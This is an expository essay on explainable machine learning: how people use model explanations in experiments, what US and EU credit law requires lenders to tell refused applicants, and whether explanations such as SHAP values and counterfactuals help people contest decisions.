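$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}.$$

Someone who starts at $600,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $800,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. This measure distinguishes people who changed their minds from people who already agreed with the model. Weight of advice also did not differ meaningfully between the clear two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature one.

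These results suggest that a lender should have its officer look at the application before he sees the score, and should flag unusual applications for him, neither of which requires an explanation. The results don't count against interpretable models in general, since people were no better at judging ordinary predictions from the opaque version.

### Can data scientists read the graphs?

Most people who use a model have never studied one, so specialists might do better. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists and machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used a GAM and its graphs, and the other five used SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model with almost the same accuracy.

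The researchers had built in six common problems. For example, they had changed the ages of a tenth of the people with high incomes to 38, the average, so the predicted chance of a high income jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump. One participant accepted it, writing, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Three participants noticed that two columns both recorded education, which divides education's importance between them, and one noticed that the data listed the same kind of employer under three names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

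A survey of 197 data scientists then compared the two tools. People who saw the GAM's graphs answered more factual questions about them correctly, and with less mental effort, than people who saw SHAP plots. This favours GAMs, but few people understood either tool well. 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the score axis measured on the graphs that explain a single prediction, and over half didn't understand the axis at all.

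Some participants saw graphs with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they used the GAM. But they were no more likely than people who saw the correct graphs to mention a suspicion, and they rated the model just as ready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated it favourably. People with more experience of machine learning, and those who read the graphs more accurately, gave it lower ratings.

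### When the explanation should give the model away

A doctor can see that a picture highlights the wrong part of the body without understanding a score axis. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study published in 2023 in which Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would use this kind of clue. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnosed patients with respiratory failure from real cases that included chest X-rays. Without help, they were right about 73% of the time. Everyone also saw some cases with a model's predictions, and a randomly chosen half also saw heatmaps of the image regions that most influenced each prediction.

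A reasonably accurate model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. According to Healthcare Dive, adding heatmaps recovered 2.3 of those points, a difference that could be due to chance.

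The heatmaps therefore revealed the fault but did not prevent most of the harm. One possible reason is that a clinician who sees a strange heatmap can't tell whether the model or the explanation method has gone wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues note that people generally can't tell these two causes apart. A clinician who blames the explanation method may reasonably keep trusting the prediction.

Other medical trials show how much the result depends on whether the advice is ever wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but its participants received only correct advice. Under those conditions, even an empty explanation could improve accuracy by making people more willing to follow the advice.

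*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. In one, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction. The last gain was not statistically significant. As in many of these studies, most of the improvement came from seeing the prediction.

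### Explanations in prose

Many people find a paragraph easier to follow than a graph. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which a language model turned SHAP values into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93% of cases, and they understood the model's reasoning much better. But the stories didn't change how often users' own decisions agreed with the model's.

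Marusich and colleagues ran a larger experiment that did measure accuracy. They asked 320 people to predict, from a short table of facts, either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone had a high income. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Three quarters of the participants also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

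None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than without one, but much of this increase came from people following wrong predictions. More persuasive explanations didn't make people follow predictions more often than neutral ones did, perhaps because readers found the most extreme ones unconvincing. The share of people who were more accurate than the model was about 30% with predictions alone, 31% with neutral explanations and about 23% with persuasive ones, though these differences could be due to chance. GPT-4o was explaining its own answers, so nobody knows whether the explanations were faithful.

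In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer and 48.8% after then also seeing its explanation, while their confidence rose. They knew that the system was right about 76% of the time, so they could have done much better by always accepting its answers. The study was small, with about 27 participants if its published statistics are correct.

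*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable of these trials, in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 difficult cases with scans. One group worked alone. Another saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a third saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, and a fourth saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

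Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct errors, but their other results make this doubtful. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses, which were right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% otherwise. The radiologists in the fourth group therefore received slightly better advice as well as the reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this statistically. However, they found no significant effect when they looked only at cases where the advice was equally good in every group. That comparison used fewer cases and left out those where the advice could make the most difference.

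The rates of over-reliance are more informative. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% with almost no explanation. With the ranked list, they followed the wrong first choice in 80.0% of cases. The list seems to have made its first entry more convincing, even though doctors often compare several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early.

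*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested prose versions of SHAP values for a model that forecasts a household's electricity use. The judges were the same two language models that had written the prose. When estimating how large the forecast's error was, they were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the model's performance figures, and 39.2% when they also had the prose. The prose didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and it seemed to make the judges worse at recognising unusual inputs for which the forecast was unreliable. Tests on people are still needed, and these results suggest what to test.

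### Do experiments understate the benefit?

Defenders of explanations can object that most of these participants had little at stake. Someone who earns $2.50 for pricing two dozen apartments has less reason to study a model than a doctor treating a patient does, and has no time to learn where it tends to fail. Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that results may depend on the task, and cite an experiment in which explanations helped people pick mushrooms.

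Using experts doesn't remove the problem. The clinicians, neurosurgeons and radiologists all worked in their own fields, but only the radiologists showed a clear gain from explanations, and that gain may have come partly from better advice. Their tasks were also artificial, since none of them was treating the patients. Real work could make people more careful, but a loan officer with 80 applications to review in a morning might be less careful than a paid volunteer. He may not learn much from experience either, because he may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and he never finds out whether the applicants he refused would have repaid.

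A better objection is that many experiments give people nothing to check the explanation against. The apartment buyers, for example, had the same eight facts as the model. By contrast, a loan officer who reads that a 42% debt ratio counted against our applicant can ask her for her loan statements. Mishra and colleagues cite research finding that people's ability to verify a claim themselves predicts their reliance better than explanations do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) offers similar evidence from an experiment in which 208 people checked facts with an AI system's help. Those who said they relied on the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less tended to use the underlying evidence. This is only an association, but it suggests giving the officer the loan statements along with the list of contributions.

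Explanations may also be more useful to auditors, who examine a model before or during its use, than to people who decide individual cases. An auditor can compare hundreds of explanations. If one heatmap highlights bone, the cause might be a fault in the explanation method, but an auditor would find it hard to dismiss a hundred such heatmaps, all from patients over 80. The doctors and researchers who found the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model were acting as auditors.

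Kaur and colleagues' study of data scientists comes closest to testing this idea, and most of the participants would have made poor auditors on their own. A team would have done better, because only one member has to notice a problem. If a lender had picked three of the 11 participants at random and pooled their findings, the chance that at least one would have questioned the false ages would have been 79%, compared with 36% for one person working alone. The chance that at least one of the three would have questioned the employer listed under three names would have been only 27%. An audit team would therefore also need automatic checks for duplicates and filled-in values, and a way to get its members' doubts to whoever decides whether to use the model.

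Unlike the officer and the auditor, the applicant knows things about her own debts that nobody at the lender does, and she isn't trying to judge whether the model is right about borrowers in general. The closest test of what she needs is counterfactual simulation, in which people say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The 2026 review of medical imaging describes a trial with 118 non-experts in which counterfactual explanations scored higher than LIME and another method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. A lender could test its letters in a similar way by sending them to volunteers with invented files, some containing a wrong debt figure, and counting how many find the error.

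## What explanation does the law require, and can a person use it to contest a decision?

The law sets the minimum that a lender's refusal letter must contain. Applicants in the United States have a right to the main reasons for the refusal. In the European Union, applicants also have a right to contest it, though the law there is vaguer about what the lender has to tell them.

### The American rules

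The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, religion, sex and marital status. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, applies the act through rules called Regulation B. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant a statement of its specific, principal reasons (CFPB, 2024). Under section 1002.9(b)(2), quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, the lender can't simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

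Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision once her application is complete. Its reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. No specific number of reasons is required, but more than four are unlikely to help her. The lender must give a principal reason even if it would puzzle her, as the age of her car might. But it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that she has lived at her address for too short a time.

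The commentary also covers lenders that combine a model with a human reviewer. If the model refuses an applicant, the lender's stated reasons must come from the model. If the model passes the applicant but a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the model scored the same factors. A lender therefore can't have an officer write a more presentable reason for a refusal its model had already made.

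The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. In 2022 it said that lenders must give applicants specific reasons, however complex their algorithms are. In the 2023 circular, which Compliance Alliance reproduces, it warned lenders against broad or vague reasons. For example, a lender that considered only bank references should say "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references", although the CFPB's own sample form lists the broader phrase.

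Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on May 12, 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular among the documents withdrawn with it. According to NCLC, a consumer-law organisation, the bureau acted because its policy is now to avoid issuing guidance, and did not dispute what the documents said. The act and the regulation don't depend on the circulars, and in August 2026 the commentary still contained all the rules described here. Lenders that use opaque models therefore have the same duties as before, but no longer have an official statement that says so.

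Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024. The original version would have required a company that used AI to refuse someone a loan to give the principal reasons, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. The state has since amended the law, and the amended version takes effect in January 2027, so it won't cover a loan refused in December 2026.

### The European rules

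Suppose the applicant had gone to a bank in the European Union instead. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises them. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

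The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble, and scholars have long disputed whether that right exists (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025, *The explanation dialogues*). Article 15 does entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences of the processing.

The EU's Court of Justice has strengthened these rights in two cases about credit scores. One concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that sells scores to lenders (C-634/21). In December 2023 the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Without this ruling, the agency could say it had only calculated a score, and the lender could say a person had made the decision.

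National courts had disagreed about how much detail Article 15 requires. Górski reports that courts in Amsterdam and Austria asked companies to disclose only the overall weights of their factors. These can mislead an applicant, because a model may give income half the weight overall even though credit history decided her case. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of a credit score (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22). It held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's own data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. The ruling seems to exclude explanations that give only overall weights. If a company claims that the information is a trade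 secret, it has to show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit is more specific. Member states had to apply it through their national laws from November 20, 2026. Its Article 18 applies whenever a lender's assessment of a borrower involves automated processing, so the lender can't avoid it by having an officer sign each refusal. The borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. She can also give her view and ask for a review. Lenders must base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, which gives her a legal argument if the lender used the wrong figure for her debt.

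Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, which include credit scoring. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). An applicant probably can't rely on Article 86 before then.

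Article 86 may not help her afterwards either, because it applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that the credit directive displaces it for credit scoring. This seems right for consumers, but the directive doesn't cover people borrowing for a business, so they might still need Article 86.

### Two notices for one applicant

The shortest notice that Regulation B seems to allow would list only a recent missed payment, the debt-to-income ratio and the number of recent credit applications. It could be identical whether the lender used the four-feature scorecard or an opaque model with a SHAP ranking. It would give no figures, so our applicant couldn't tell that the lender had recorded her debt-to-income ratio as 42% when it was 37%.

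The commentary suggests two ways to select reasons from a scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose that people who only just pass have an average debt ratio of 26%, an income of $43,000 and three recent applications, and that 60% of them have recently missed a payment. The scorecard then gives these differences:

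| | Compared with people who just passed | Compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | −0.48 | −0.90 |
| Debt ratio | −0.80 | −0.60 |
| Credit applications | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Income | +0.10 | +0.10 |

One method ranks her debt first, and the other ranks her missed payment first. With four features, the choice of method affects only the order of the reasons, but with 40 it could determine which four reasons she sees. Regulation B permits both methods, and any other that gives substantially similar results.

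Both methods assume that each factor has its own score. An opaque model has no such scores, so it is unclear what a "substantially similar" result would be. SHAP with marginal filling-in is the natural substitute, since for an additive model it exactly reproduces the scorecard's differences. Conditional filling-in is legally riskier because it can give credit to a feature the model ignores, and a notice citing that feature would probably break the rule that reasons must relate only to factors actually scored.

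A lender can tell the applicant more than the minimum. With the scorecard, it could write:

> We refused your application because your score was −1.3. We approve scores of 0 or more. A typical approved customer scores 1.0. Compared with that customer, you lost 1.2 for a payment you missed seven months ago, 0.9 for a debt-to-income ratio of 42% and 0.3 for five credit applications in six months. You gained 0.1 for an income of $48,000. Nothing else affected your score.

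With an opaque model and SHAP, the notice might be:

> We refused your application because we estimated your risk of default at 75%, and we refuse applications with a risk above 50%. The average applicant's risk is 30%. Yours was higher mainly because of a payment you missed seven months ago (22 points), a debt-to-income ratio of 42% (17 points) and five credit applications in six months (8 points). Your income lowered it by 2 points.

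Both notices would let her spot a wrong figure. If she can prove that she made the payment on time, she can use the scorecard notice to add back 1.2 and see that her score would be −0.1, which is still a refusal. If she can also prove that her debt ratio was 37%, she gets another 0.25 and passes with a score of 0.15. She therefore knows before she complains that she needs both corrections.

With the SHAP notice, she might subtract 22 points from 75% and conclude that the lender would have refused her anyway at 53%. But the 22 points are an average over situations in which her other features are unknown. If the lender ran the model on her corrected file, it might get 45% and approve her. Because of the notice, she could drop a complaint that would have succeeded. The lender could prevent this by running the model without the missed payment and printing the result, the kind of information the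 court recommended in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

Sovrano and colleagues rate SHAP more highly. They scored ten explanation methods against what they took Article 86 to require, and SHAP came first with 0.80 out of 1, ahead of anchors with 0.68. But the scores come from their own ratings, which they drafted with ChatGPT and then revised. SHAP got full marks for naming only features that influence the output, although not every version of SHAP does this. Sovrano and colleagues say the scores don't prove compliance, and they didn't test whether a person could use an explanation to contest a decision.

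### Changing the next decision or reversing the last one

A notice can help the applicant with recourse, if she accepts the refusal and plans to reapply, or with contestability, if she thinks that the lender got it wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues think that researchers have neglected contestability partly because nobody had defined it precisely. They distinguish three decisions:

$$d^*=y,\qquad d(x)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }p(x)>\tau\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases},\qquad \hat d(\tilde x)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

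A decision of 1 means approval. The outcome $y$ is 1 if she would repay, so $d^*$ is the decision a lender with perfect foresight would make. The true probability of repayment for people with her features $x$ is $p(x)$, and $\tau$ is the lender's cut-off. The lender knows neither $y$ nor $p$, so it bases its actual decision $\hat d$ on its model's estimate $\hat p$ and on the values in its records, $\tilde x$, which may be wrong.

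A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from $d^*$ and epistemically contestable if it differs from $d(x)$. If people like our applicant really have a 21% chance of repaying, the refusal is epistemically correct, but it is normatively incorrect if she would have repaid. If people like her really have a 60% chance, she can contest the refusal epistemically even if she would have defaulted.

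These definitions cover only objections based on the lender's own standards. They exclude objections that its cut-off is too strict or that it shouldn't use debt at all. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this approach because people settle most disputes by negotiation, and a lender will find it hard to dismiss an argument based on its own rules. The approach also excludes objections about discrimination, which they acknowledge as a separate ground for contesting a decision.

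### Why an odd explanation proves so little

An applicant might notice that an explanation conflicts with common sense. For example, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a deep decision tree on data from a set of 1,000 German credit records. The tree refused one applicant a loan of 1,344, and the closest counterfactual explanation they found was that it would have approved a loan of 1,382. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight, meaning that asking for more money counted in this applicant's favor.

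Different decisions for two nearly identical applicants look like strong evidence of a mistake, but they don't show which decision is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial model. Each applicant has a rating between 0 and 1 that equals the true probability of repayment, and the cut-off for approval is 0.5. The model doubles ratings below 0.5, so it estimates 0.4 for a woman with a rating of 0.2 and refuses her, but estimates 0.52 for a man with a rating of 0.26 and approves him. The mistake is his approval, because both applicants' true probabilities are below the cut-off and both should have been refused.

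They prove similar results for three pairs of explanations and intuitions, even when the intuition is correct:

- A counterfactual can conflict with the intuition that similar people should get the same decision. This shows that the model makes a wrong decision for someone nearby.
- LIME can conflict with the intuition that a feature should work in a particular direction. This shows only that some estimate nearby is wrong, which may not affect any decision.
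- An anchor can conflict with the intuition that certain facts are sufficient for approval. This again shows a wrong decision somewhere nearby.

The LIME result also holds only if LIME's line $g$ fits the model closely. The average squared gap between $g$ and $\hat p$ must be smaller than the variance of $w_kx_k$ among the made-up applicants, where $w_k$ is the weight with the wrong sign. Otherwise the line might slope the wrong way only because it fits badly. In the artificial model, the estimate falls as ratings rise above 0.5, when it should increase. Someone with a rating of 0.6 gets an estimate of 0.8, and LIME's line correctly slopes downward there, yet every decision for ratings between 0.5 and 0.7 is right.

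An anchor allows some exceptions, so it conflicts with an intuition only if more cases fit both than the anchor allows as exceptions. In the German data, under a small tree, everyone with a low value for checking-account status who wanted a loan for more than 31.5 months was refused. Freiesleben and colleagues compared this with the intuition that people with good savings should get such loans. Ten past applicants fitted both rules, so the conflict was real, but it didn't show which of them deserved a loan.

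The mathematics is sound, but it may make counterfactuals look weaker than they are. If two nearly identical people should get the same decision and don't, exactly one of the decisions is wrong. Without further information, the refused applicant has no reason to assume that the wrong decision was the other person's, and that seems a good reason for someone to look at her file again.

The intuition about similar people is the weak point. Any lender with a cut-off will approve someone just above it and refuse someone almost identical just below it, and both decisions can be correct. Very close counterfactuals occur mostly near the cut-off, where this intuition is least reliable. The German example is more convincing because the change also went in the wrong direction.

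Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error and so justifies a review, and it meets the overturn standard if it justifies reversing the decision. They define contestability by the triggering standard, while Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that meets the overturn standard. A strange counterfactual could therefore justify a review even though it couldn't justify a reversal. But Freiesleben and colleagues point out that most models make errors on inputs close to almost everyone's, so a lender that accepted any such error as a reason for review might have to review nearly every refusal.

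### Evidence that can reverse a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that bear on the applicant's own case. One is that equally well-supported models disagree about her, which sets a minimum on the chance that the lender's model is wrong. She can't discover this herself, so they want the lender to build a random sample of comparable models, without looking at her file, and report the disagreement among them. A small sample tends to make the minimum too low, which favours the lender. Even so, a 30% chance of error seems a better reason for a careful review than for automatic approval.

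An applicant has a stronger case if the lender used wrong data. If she proves that her true features are $x$ and not the recorded $\tilde x$, and the lender's own model approves $x$, the lender can defend its refusal only by arguing that its model is wrong. To make this case, she needs to see the figures on file and find out what the model would decide with the corrected ones. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose what-if access, which would let her run the model on a limited set of relevant inputs. The scorecard notice already lets her do this.

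Lenders may worry that such access would reveal their models. Five well-chosen queries that returned probabilities would reveal the scorecard, because its formula has only five unknown numbers, so a lender that uses one might as well publish it. Reconstructing a large opaque model would take far more queries, so allowing each applicant a few would reveal much less.

Evidence the model didn't use can also justify a reversal. Suppose our applicant's largest loan ends next month, which her debt ratio doesn't show. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence and compare it to the essay drafts a student might show when accused of cheating. They appeal to the principle that people should base beliefs on all available evidence. They also offer a proof that, if a lender's estimates are perfect, using more features won't increase its wrong decisions on average.

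As stated, that proof works only for a cut-off of 0.5. Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, and 100 applicants each appear to have a 94% chance. It approves everyone and makes six mistakes. New evidence then shows that 50 of them are certain to repay and the other 50 have an 88% chance. The lender now refuses the second 50 and makes 44 mistakes, because 44 of them would have repaid. It may still be better off, since a default costs much more than refusing someone who would have repaid. The principle still holds if the lender weighs each mistake by its cost, but more evidence won't always reduce the number of wrong refusals.

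Overruling evidence also puts the burden on the applicant to argue that the new fact would raise her chance of repaying above the cut-off, because the lender usually has no model that includes it. If she needs only a slightly higher score, the end of a large loan is probably enough, but with a score of −1.3, her ratio would have to fall to 16%.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to all this evidence. Article 22 lets them express their point of view, which could include new facts, and under recital 71 companies should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. The argument is strongest for inaccurate data. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* partly supports what-if access, since the court favoured telling people how other data would have changed the result, but it didn't say they could run the model themselves. These texts give much less support for a duty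 to train a hundred alternative models.

American law is less helpful to the applicant. Regulation B entitles her to reasons but not to a review. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to tell her if it relied on a credit report, and lets her dispute errors in that report with the credit bureau. Even if the bureau corrects her debt figure, she may have to apply again.

### What counterfactuals can still do

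Counterfactuals are much stronger evidence when the objection is discrimination. If a model would have approved our applicant had she belonged to another ethnic group, with everything else the same, she doesn't have to show that she would have repaid, because her ethnicity should not have affected the decision. Huang and Grote think that such a counterfactual can by itself justify demanding a reversal, even if a smaller change to her file would also have led to approval.

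The other example is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder. Employers rejected him for low-skilled jobs after he took personality tests. A counterfactual could confirm that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that his illness had affected the result and was irrelevant to the work. Reports from his earlier jobs could help show that it was irrelevant, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have no such reports.

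The counterfactual that reveals discrimination can be hard to find. An employer's model might reject a black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were changed. Someone checking for discrimination therefore has to test combinations of changes, and there are seven for three yes-or-no characteristics and 1,023 for ten. A company that chose which counterfactuals to disclose could easily leave out the one that showed discrimination.

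Huang and Grote propose letting people choose their own counterfactuals and try several of them. Companies would have to limit the number, since repeated queries can expose private information about others. Many people wouldn't know what to ask, so Huang and Grote also propose providing case workers who know the model and the law. This would be expensive, and they don't estimate the cost. For simple errors in the data, they recommend showing people their records and asking whether the figures are right, which is much cheaper.

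### What legal experts made of sample explanations

Few people have a case worker, and even specialists struggle with the usual explanations. State and colleagues showed legal experts several explanations of a random forest's decision to refuse a loan. Nine experts answered a questionnaire as the bank's legal consultant, and six were interviewed. All of them saw an overall SHAP ranking. Each also saw two explanations of individual decisions, drawn from SHAP values, counterfactuals from the program DiCE, and rules from the program LORE.

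Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. The overall SHAP ranking did worst, since it contained nothing about the customer's own case. The experts were evenly divided on whether a customer could use the individual SHAP values to contest the decision. A small majority thought the counterfactuals would help a customer contest it, but most didn't think they would help anyone check whether the decision was lawful. One expert liked that customers could verify their data, while another couldn't see how the counterfactuals would reveal discrimination.

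Half of the refusals in the study were mistaken because the customer was a good risk. The experts gave nearly the same answers about these refusals as about the correct ones. This may be because the questions were about the explanations, not the decisions, but it is consistent with the view that people can learn little from such explanations about whether a particular refusal was right.

The study is too small to rank the methods, since only four people assessed the LORE rules and only six assessed the counterfactuals. The experts were also guessing what an average customer would understand, and nobody tried to contest a decision. One expert said that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". This is legally correct, but a customer who doesn't understand the explanation will find it hard to say what was wrong with the decision.

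### A legal argument in place of a technical explanation

Górski thinks better charts won't solve this problem. He calls purely technical explanations a regulatory fiction, because a company can formally comply with the law without telling the customer anything useful. He bases the duty to justify a refusal on the credit directive, which requires an explanation of the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. He notes that Berlin's data protection authority has already required companies to justify automated decisions.

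In such a justification, the bank might tell our applicant that it must lend only to people who are likely to repay, that its records show a recent missed payment and debts that take up 42% of her income, and that borrowers in this position have often defaulted. She could dispute each step. She might produce a receipt for the payment, correct the debt figure or question whether the bank's past borrowers resemble her. A list of SHAP values would suggest the first two objections but not the third.

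If the model had in fact refused her mainly because of her credit applications, this letter would break the American rule that reasons must describe the factors scored. In Europe, it would conflict with the court's demand for the principles actually applied to her data. Górski suggests that language models could write these justifications from the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. This would make convincing letters easier to produce, and the rules would have to ensure that each letter gave the model's real reasons.

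The bank can put the scorecard's calculation and the argument in the same letter, so the applicant can check that they match, but with the opaque model she has to trust that someone at the bank has checked this.

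## What must be added before an explanation can be used in a working system?

A lender that wants to put SHAP values in its refusal letters must do most of the work after computing them. It has to know where every figure came from, turn the numbers into sentences, update the explanations when the model changes and make someone responsible for fixing mistakes. Papers about explanation methods rarely cover this work. The organisations that first tried these methods mostly avoided it by using the explanations only internally.

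### Who reads the explanations?

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who didn't yet use explanations, and the rest described how organisations had used them. Most explanations went to engineers checking a model before its release. Of the eight uses listed in the paper's table, five served engineers, three served staff such as loan officers, and none served the people affected by the decisions.

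One organisation in the study helped financial institutions explain their credit models. Before a launch, risk analysts checked the Shapley values to see whether the model relied on the features a person would use. Customer-service staff could also use them to tell someone, for example, that age had accounted for 55% of the outcome. Applicants didn't see the explanations directly, although the organisation hoped they eventually would.

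Even the explanations for loan officers had passed only a weak test, which was that the features' contributions add up to the prediction. Shapley values always add up this way, so the test could not have exposed a bad choice of reference point or a misleading split between features. The organisation also found that LIME's explanations clashed with people's intuitions, but this is evidence about how plausible the explanations seemed, not about how faithful they were to the model.

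Other organisations' problems were more practical. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. The calculation took too long, and it kept picking out the same few outliers, who were unlike other customers but influenced everyone's premium.

These interviews predate tabular foundation models and today's language models, so the mix of readers may well have changed. They are still a useful record of what stopped people from showing explanations to customers: slow calculations, private data in the training records, and explanations that the organisation's own experts disagreed with.

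### A seizure score that doctors add up themselves

The 2HELPS2B score estimates the risk of seizures in hospital patients from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Ustun and Rudin's RiskSLIM method produced it. The score has six items. Patients get one point each for an earlier seizure, a pattern faster than 2 hertz, isolated epileptic discharges, any of three repeating patterns, and fast or sharp activity on top of a pattern. Brief bursts of rhythmic activity add two points. With $s$ points, the estimated risk is

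$$\frac{1}{1+e^{3-s}},$$

or about 5% for no points, 12% for one, 27% for two and 50% for three.

Nobody needs a separate explanation of the result, because the doctor has just done the calculation. Obtaining the inputs is harder. The score gives the same patient a risk of 27% if the reader sees isolated discharges in the recording and 12% if the reader doesn't. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* notes that the score builds on the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society's standard terms for EEG patterns. These terms help make the patterns measurable features, because a second specialist can check them against a shared definition. But a hospital without specialists to read the recordings can't use the score.

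Researchers have validated 2HELPS2B as a predictor of seizures in critically ill patients, and some are now looking at whether it can predict other outcomes. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* compares the score with whether patients regained consciousness and whether they died in hospital, and states that any use for prognosis needs careful validation. A prognosis would rest on the same points and the same explanation as a seizure prediction, but neither would justify telling a family that a patient is unlikely to wake.

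### Child-welfare screeners and 461 factors

The child-welfare model whose odd feature names confused social workers predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. It used 461 features and was a LASSO regression, a linear model whose fitting procedure pushes weak weights to zero. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 screeners and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing the model.

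The screeners first tried it on old cases, with the usual case details and the model's score but no explanation of the score. They tended to ignore the score when it disagreed with them, and one team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately. Zytek and colleagues then designed five displays:

- each feature's contribution to this child's score, calculated with SHAP
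- a "sandbox" for changing a few features and seeing the new score
- similar past cases
- the overall importance of each feature
- the typical features of past children with a given score

The screeners objected to the display of similar cases before the formal test began. Their profession discourages judging a family by its resemblance to another, because this can lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies. The display was therefore unsuitable for them, however accurately it described the model.

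Thirteen screeners then used the other four displays in 73 case analyses. They called the contributions helpful in 91.8% of the analyses, the typical features in 20.5%, the sandbox in 16.4% and overall importance in none. This strongly suggests that the screeners liked the contributions, but not that they made better decisions. The case descriptions were real, with changed names, but the feature values were artificial, so there were no real outcomes to compare the decisions with.

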